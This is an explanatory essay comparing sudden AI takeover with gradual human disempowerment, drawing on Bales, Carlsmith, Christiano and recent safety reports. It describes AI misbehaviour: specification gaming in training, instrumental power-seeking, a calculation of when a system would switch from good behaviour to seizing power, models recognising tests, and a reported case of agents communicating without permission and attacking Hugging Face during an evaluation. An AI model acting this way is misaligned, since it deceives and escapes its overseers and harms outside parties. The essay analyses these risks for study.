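An AI system much weaker than humanity can't control people. A much stronger one would gain little from controlling them, because it could do all the work itself and would have nothing to fear from them. Bales calls the range between these extremes the Goldilocks zone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, focus on a similar range of "moderate power", where they expect most AI systems to be in the short and medium term.

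If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through a zone where they could overpower humanity but still need it. But the zone may not exist, because any system that could overpower humanity might also be able to do without it. A system might also leave the zone and no longer have a reason to control people. The zone would be wider if a system's abilities were uneven. For example, a system that can break into a power station's computers may still need people to repair the turbines.

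Competition for scarce resources could harm people even if there is no such zone. A company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse harms the frogs living there, though it neither needs their labour nor fears them. A very capable AI system with a broadly scoped goal might take the land and energy that people live on without trying to control anyone. This could happen only if AI systems needed so much of some resources that supply couldn't grow fast enough to meet both their needs and people's.

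### Whether trade would serve AI better than force

Even an AI system that could use force might prefer to trade with people. Wars harm the winner too, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing for power, people could also side with some against others. Bales therefore says the argument for disempowerment is most straightforward if force works better than trade, which he thinks is far from inevitable.

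Salib and Goldstein, who also helped develop the A-corp proposal, model this choice as a game between humans and AI. They start from current law, under which AI systems are property. An owner can switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the owner's, and the system can't keep anything it earns. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

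Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, each gaining 3 points a round.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3 each per round, for as long as trade lasts |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, more than it could get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then do best by trading.

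The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion needs two more conditions. One is that each side trusts the other not to attack. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so if both sides expect war, both will still attack.

The other condition is that trade lasts long enough. If there is a probability q after each round that trade ends for good, the total that each side can expect is

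3 / q

The expected total is more than 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. If q is 0.1%, the total is 3,000, so attacking a peaceful partner yields more. Trade might end because AI systems no longer need anything from people.

Whether AI systems continue to need people depends largely on what is scarce. Suppose repairing a server takes a robot 5 hours of a chip's time and 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while a human doing the same job uses 50 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and travel. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI system gains by hiring the human, because it can use the chip for something more valuable. If energy is scarce, hiring the human wastes 40 kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would then no longer protect people, and that AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. Chips and electricity could both limit AI's growth,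 so it is hard to know which case would apply.

Research on human conflicts gives some support to the case for trade. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as linked it to conflict. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Bales cites a study in which trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while trade with many partners could make it more likely. This was because each country relied less on any one partner. Competition among AI systems might therefore give people allies but also make each system less dependent on trade with people.

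Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is less optimistic about peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources both sides want, and the winner would get the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, so both would prefer to split the resources equally. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements about the odds are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought.

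Growth in AI's power also makes peace harder to keep. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 20% chance in ten years, and most of the resources at stake will become available after that. Suppose also that a war at either time would destroy a fifth of the resources. Humans can expect 56% from a war now. In ten years, AI systems could expect 64% from a war, so they would have no reason to accept less, and humans would get at most 36%. AI systems could promise now to take a smaller share later, but nobody could make them keep the promise. Humans would therefore have a reason to attack early, and AI systems would have a reason to attack first.

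Slow shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones because the two sides can keep adjusting their agreement. But if AI kept growing stronger, each adjustment would probably favour AI, and people could lose most of their influence through a long series of peaceful bargains.

### AI systems that employ people on good terms

Suppose AI-run companies employ most people in a town and pay them more than human employers did. The workers can afford better lives than before, so they are not incapacitated. The people who lose most are the managers AI replaced and the owners of companies that closed. The town also loses some say over what its economy produces, though residents can still vote.

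Whether the companies dominate their workers depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales finds two answers in the work of the philosopher Amy Allen. On the first, people with power over others must use it with the aim of benefiting them. The AI companies fail this test because they pay well to get good workers rather than to help them. On the second, the workers only have to benefit, whatever the companies' motive, so the companies pass.

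Bales favours the first answer, though he adds that the benefits can still outweigh the harm of domination. That answer seems to me too strict as a test of what is special about AI, because most human employers also hire people for profit.

A more practical test is whether workers can leave. If the town has ten employers, one that starts treating its staff badly will lose them, but workers with only one possible employer have to hope it stays generous.

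### AI systems that control almost everything beyond Earth

Bales also imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The AI systems would therefore give up very little by leaving Earth alone. They might leave it alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky.

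People lose nothing compared with today, since nobody controls the other stars now, but they lose nearly everything compared with a future in which humans settle the galaxy. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement because people have no say over most of civilisation, but leaves somewhat open whether it is really disempowerment.

Why AI systems leave Earth alone also matters. If they do so only out of kindness, people depend on that kindness lasting, but if people can deter an attack, they still have some power of their own.

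### Many modest systems that use up what people need

People could also become incapacitated even if no AI system has ambitious goals. Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of electricity and its households need 30. A thousand AI systems each buy 0.08 gigawatts to do ordinary work for their customers. Together they use 80 gigawatts, which leaves 20 for the households.

The households can no longer heat and light their homes properly, although no AI system has power over them or uses more than 0.08% of the supply. The systems' customers gain, at least those who live outside the region. Switching off one system would hardly help, since the households need as much electricity as 125 systems use. Making each system obey its owner wouldn't help either, because each one already does. The region would have to build more power stations or limit the total electricity that AI systems use, much as governments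 limit fishing.

Bales mentions this possibility in his footnotes, comparing such systems to locusts stripping an area of its plants. He sets it aside because the interaction of many systems would need its own paper. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of interaction. In that argument, competition can have the same effect as broadly scoped goals, because a company whose AI systems use few resources may lose its customers to one whose systems use more.

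His verdict therefore applies mainly to takeover. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and seek power without limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tend to make these assumptions, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative and considers the matter unsettled. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. AI has become much more capable since he wrote this in 2024, which makes the first assumption easier to accept but provides little evidence about the other two.

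### Whether a comfortable loss is still a loss

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even this outcome would be a disaster. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. On this view, a pet with a kind owner isn't free, even if it can roam the whole house, because the owner could confine it at any time.

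Governments also interfere in people's choices, but citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks people could do neither with a superintelligent AI. Even if the AI asked people what they wanted and did it, they would depend on the AI continuing to do so. They might also start trying to please it, as dogs and cats do with their owners. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to stop the research.

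In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. If Sparrow were right, people should also want a perfectly good God not to exist, since God could interfere in their choices at will. Luck then imagines that humans become corrupt and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI system that could stop them would be better than one that could never act against human interests, even though only the first would dominate them. According to Luck, people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop them from committing an atrocity.

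The example is good reason to think that freedom from domination isn't all that matters. However, it assumes that the AI system is good, which the people it governs may be unable to check. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. If people misjudged the system, they couldn't remove it. So even those who reject Pettit's theory have a reason to keep the ability to take power back, because it protects them against their mistakes about AI.

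A more radical view is that a peaceful transfer of influence to AI could be fair. European aristocrats lost much of their power during the industrial revolution, although many of them got richer, and few people today regret the change. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, and greatly outnumber humans, perhaps they should have more say than humans do. Bales accepts that this might be fair once such a society existed, but points out that this doesn't mean people should create one. The comparison with aristocrats also depends on AI systems having interests. If they have none, people could lose their say over the future without the AI systems being any better off.

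## How the gradual path compares with a sudden loss of control

A takeover requires AI systems that seek power, but people could lose influence gradually even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Evidence against one path may therefore be only weak evidence against the other.

### The takeover argument step by step

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do if they had power over people. His argument has six steps, here in paraphrase:

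1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that seem good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
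6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each step assumes the earlier ones, so small doubts compound. Someone who thought each of the six steps was 80% likely, given the steps before it, would think the whole argument only 26% likely to hold (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). That person might still expect a catastrophe in some other way.

Growth in compute clearly supports the first two steps, since it makes AI models more capable and cheaper to run. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out a long series of actions, so these steps are much easier to accept than they were in 2021. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 to 5.

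### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers can't fully describe what they want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure. Carlsmith gives examples of how this goes wrong. One system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. Another, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to place its hand where it looked to the human as if it were holding the object.

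Even a perfect measure might not be enough. Suppose a developer trains a system to find its way out of mazes, and a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Nobody would notice until it entered a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

More compute could make this problem worse, because a system that can try more strategies is more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reasons. People also find it harder to check the work of a more capable system. But developers can also use compute to test a system in many more situations, or to run other AI systems that check its work. The overall effect depends on whether checking improves as fast as the systems do.

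Today's models understand instructions far better than a boat-racing program does. A model asked to win a race knows that driving in circles isn't what the person meant. But Carlsmith argues that the difficulty lies in getting a system to pursue people's wishes rather than getting it to understand them. A fraudster, for example, may understand a customer's wishes perfectly and still cheat them. Still, understanding should help with training, since developers can explain what they want in ordinary language instead of reducing it to a score.

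### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

An AI system can't finish a task after someone switches it off, and money or extra compute would help it with most tasks. Systems with very different goals might therefore all try to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It applies mainly to the broadly scoped goals that Bales describes.

OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, because these helped them win. In the real world, an AI system might seek control of compute for the same reason, since more chips could let it run more copies of itself or train new systems.

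Critics point out that many intelligent people have little interest in power. Carlsmith answers that this is partly because power is hard to get. Most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could easily take resources would be more like the person crossing the street.

This reply shows only that people take power when doing so is easy and harmless. Most of them wouldn't kill someone for the cheque, even if they were sure to get away with it. The question, then, is whether training can give AI systems similar limits. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town over another, but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He accepts that such systems are possible and that training would probably select against any power-seeking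 that people could see. But he suspects they would be hard to build, because the system would have to keep ignoring something useful that it could notice.

Power is useful whatever one's history. This weakens the objection that people want power because evolution often rewarded those who sought it, whereas AI systems have a different history. A better objection is that developers actively train their systems not to seek power, which evolution never did with people.

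AI systems may also turn out to have many competing habits and no single overriding goal, much like people. It would then be harder to predict their behaviour just from the fact that power is useful. That weakens the argument that they would take over, but it gives people little reason to trust them.

### From seeking power to getting it

An AI system that wanted power would still need a way to get it. Carlsmith lists what could help, including skill at hacking, money, compute, control of automated factories and weapons, and people willing to work for it. Most of these would leave traces that people could notice. Defenders would also have AI systems, so a system would have to beat the defences of its own time, not just be better at hacking than people are today.

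One AI system would not have to do all this alone. Chimpanzees have almost no say in their future, even though no single human rules the world. Many AI systems with similar abilities could leave people in a similar position, even if the systems also competed with one another. Copies of one model might cooperate especially easily, because they could share information quickly and would probably have similar goals. The number of agents matters most here, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

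A simple calculation shows why a system might behave well for years and then stop. Let p be the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds, G what the system would gain from success, and C what it would lose if people caught it and retrained it. The attempt is worthwhile for the system if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

If the system would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, it should wait until p, its chance of success, is above 50%. Suppose p is 5% today and rises to 60% after companies have given copies of the system control of factories, bank accounts and power stations. The system's best strategy would change even though its goals stayed the same, so its good behaviour in the early years would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

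The number of developers matters too. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cheaper compute would let more developers build such systems. But their chances probably aren't independent, because developers use similar methods. If those methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, the chance of any failure stays near 5%, but a failure would affect every system at once.

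### Whether people would get a warning

Early AI systems that sought power would probably be bad at it, so people could catch them and learn from the experience. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots". He expects them to help, but gives several reasons why they might not be enough:

- Developers could fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. If they punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they would detect.
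- More capable systems are better at predicting when people would catch them. Incidents could become rarer simply because the systems had become more careful.
- Some developers might carry on anyway. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments still haven't solved climate change.

Other precedents are more hopeful. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States used much less nuclear power than they otherwise would have, perhaps less than was sensible. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. These would take time, so warnings are most useful if AI improves slowly.

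### What tests and incidents have found so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from about 100 experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The report finds that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level a loss of control would require. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told Transformer at the report's launch that some of these concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

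In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory.

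Researchers who reviewed the evidence concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. Deception had the broadest support, from seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns under artificial instructions. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

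The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about today's best models. Better evidence may also be hard to get, because a realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would have to give it a real chance to do so, which responsible researchers wouldn't allow.

The two assessments seem to disagree about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues judge this property "weakly implausible", partly because a model may have just memorised correct answers to questions about itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Both can be right, since a model might know few facts about itself and still notice that a task looks artificial. If models recognise tests, good test results are less reassuring.

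A more recent incident happened outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

The incident shows that large numbers of agents can work together in ways their developer didn't intend and harm an outside company. This makes step 4 of Carlsmith's argument more believable, although the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion. The incident doesn't show that the agents had long-term goals, wanted to keep any power they gained, or could have stopped people from shutting them down. The evaluation was also about hacking, so it may be weaker evidence about agents that answer letters or order stock.

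### Christiano's two scenarios

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure and an abrupt one. The slow failure comes from AI systems that pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a while.

The sudden loss of control involves AI systems that seek influence. They could do well in training, since behaving well is a good way to get developers to trust and use them. At first they gain influence by being useful, such as by making money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Later, society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and the systems then have less reason to cooperate.

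*What failure looks like* suggests that a sudden loss of control would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption causes others to fail, and frightened people make matters worse. It could also happen more quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and found that the automated forces ignored it.

The second scenario can therefore start from the same ordinary delegation as the first, and doesn't need a secret superintelligence that suddenly breaks out of a laboratory. The scenarios differ in what the systems do once people can no longer manage without them.

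### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, could slowly make society more fragile until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

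A cyberattack that shuts down several banks for a week would be a serious but manageable problem in a country with a trusted government and plenty of cash in circulation. The same attack could be far worse in a country where people no longer believe official announcements and all payments depend on AI. Investigators who looked only at the attack would miss most of what caused the harm.

Gradual disempowerment resembles accumulative risk, but it doesn't have to end in a collapse. It could leave a rich, stable society in which people no longer decide anything important. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply Kasirzadeh's distinction to a wider group of social risks and point out that these risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

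Researchers disagree about whether "loss of control" includes people passively giving up control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes such cases, and names the gradual growth of AI's economic, cultural and political influence as one way they could happen. Uuk and colleagues deliberately exclude them, so their verdict of "weakly plausible" applies only to systems that actively resist control. An expert's estimate of the probability of loss of control means little unless the expert says whether it includes passive cases.

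### The two paths side by side

The table compares a takeover with gradual disempowerment in their simplest forms.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Must AI seek power? | Yes, against people's wishes | No |
| Capability needed | Enough to defeat people and the AI systems that defend them | Enough to do most work better or more cheaply than people |
| Role of compute | Lets more copies act together, and is itself worth seizing | Makes AI workers cheap and plentiful, so that replacing people pays |
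| Speed | Perhaps days to months, after a long build-up | Years to decades |
| Visibility | Hard to see in advance, probably obvious once it happens | Each step is easy to see, but the overall loss isn't |
| Chance to reverse it | Good if people catch it early, very poor after it succeeds | Good at first, then worse as people come to depend on AI |
| Who might benefit | AI systems, if they have interests, and perhaps people who help them | Owners, early adopters and customers, at least for a time |
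| Evidence against it | Highly capable agents accept shutdown even when they could resist and don't suspect a test | Institutions that rely heavily on AI still change course when people object |

The two paths may differ less in speed than their names suggest. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that "gradual" may mean only a few years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as AI models affect more social and economic decisions.

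A clearer difference is that only a sudden takeover requires AI systems to seek power. If researchers proved that AI systems will never seek power, the takeover argument would fail, but companies could still replace their staff and governments could still stop needing their taxpayers. Conversely, a takeover could happen in a society where people still held almost every job, if a few AI systems were capable enough.

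The two paths also differ in where people could stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a catastrophe as a chain in which harm spreads, attempts to intervene fail, and society can't recover. Better containment of dangerous agents could break this chain but do nothing to stop people from gradually handing over control.

### Whether aligning each AI system would be enough

Some researchers think the gradual loss of human influence would mostly cease to be a problem if developers could align every AI system with its user, so that it reliably tried to do what the user wanted. People don't want to lose their influence, so an aligned assistant would warn them about decisions that put it at risk and help them agree on rules to protect it.

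Carlsmith mentions the AI researcher Andrew Critch's view that interactions among many people and many AI systems are a more important problem than aligning single systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if developers could align single systems with their designers, but he doesn't argue the point. Christiano presents both of his scenarios as results of failing to align AI. When a reader suggested other dangers, such as groups of people using AI to lock in bad values, Christiano replied that these were separate problems, though aligned AI might help with them.

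Critics reply that each AI system could serve its own user well while competition still reduces everyone's influence. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, offers an example in its summary of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues. A company's board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price collapses because the AI had a much better strategy. The system hasn't deceived or disobeyed anyone, but the board will probably hesitate to overrule it again.

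Suppose ten ports employ human dispatchers, who decide which ships unload first. A port that replaces them with AI saves $5 million a year. But each port that switches leaves fewer trained dispatchers for all ten to call on if the AI fails, which costs every port $1 million a year. A port that switches therefore gains $4 million a year, whatever the others do. If all ten switch, each saves $5 million but loses $10 million, leaving it $5 million a year worse off than if none had switched.

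An aligned adviser would explain this to each port's owner and recommend an agreement to keep the dispatchers. Each port could still gain $4 million by breaking the agreement secretly. The agreement holds if

d × F > $4 million

where d is the chance of catching a port that cheats and F is the fine. With a fine of $10 million, inspectors would have to catch more than 40% of cheats. AI could help a great deal here, for example by checking every port's records without revealing them to its competitors. The optimists are right that better advice and cheaper inspections can solve some problems that look hopeless today.

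Now suppose the costs fall on the people who live near the ports instead of the owners. Aligned AI can correct people's mistakes about their interests, but it can't remove the conflict between the owners' interests and the residents'. The owners have no reason to sign an agreement, and advisers that serve them faithfully would tell them to switch. The residents' AI assistants could tell them to demand a law, but this helps only if the residents can still get one passed.

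The optimists therefore have to assume several things:

- AI systems serve people's long-term interests as well as their immediate requests.
- The people who stand to lose influence have AI systems about as good as those of the people who stand to gain.
- People receive the warnings, and act on them, while they still have enough influence to change the rules.
- Competitors can check one another's promises and punish those who break them.

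The pessimists, too, have to assume that keeping people in charge puts those who do it at enough of a disadvantage that they fall behind. They also have to assume that competition stays strong even after everyone understands where it is leading, and that laws and treaties fail to contain it despite much better tools for negotiating them and checking compliance. The assumption about laws and treaties is more plausible for rival countries than for the ten ports, because no world government can fine a country that cheats.

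Aligned AI would therefore probably make the gradual problem much easier without removing it. It would help most where people share an interest and lack only information or trust, and least where a few people gain from everyone else's loss of influence. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, one that people face only after solving alignment. But people have already started delegating to AI, so society may have to deal with both problems at once.

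### How each path could affect the other

Gradual delegation could make a takeover easier. To take control of a factory run by people, an AI system would have to persuade, pay or threaten them, whereas it might only need to hack an automated one. If the system already managed the factory, it wouldn't need to hack it. Each decision to delegate raises p, the chance in the earlier calculation that a seizure of power succeeds.

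Delegation could also remove people's ability to respond. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would eventually be unable to reverse it because they would have no other way to get the work done. The workers could also stop them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would by then be an AI system that didn't want the change. A takeover at that stage might involve no fighting.

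An early incident could instead slow delegation down. If agents stole money from a large bank, other banks might keep more human staff and regulators might limit what agents can do without approval. Those measures would make a takeover harder and preserve skills and jobs that give people influence. But *What failure looks like* warns that if developers are good at stopping small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that is serious enough to change policy without being fatal.

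The response to an incident could also make gradual disempowerment worse. A government might put all powerful AI systems under one security agency and use them to watch for dangerous agents everywhere else. This could make a takeover less likely. But the agency would control a huge AI workforce and need very few people to run it, so citizens would be more exposed to a government that no longer depends on them.
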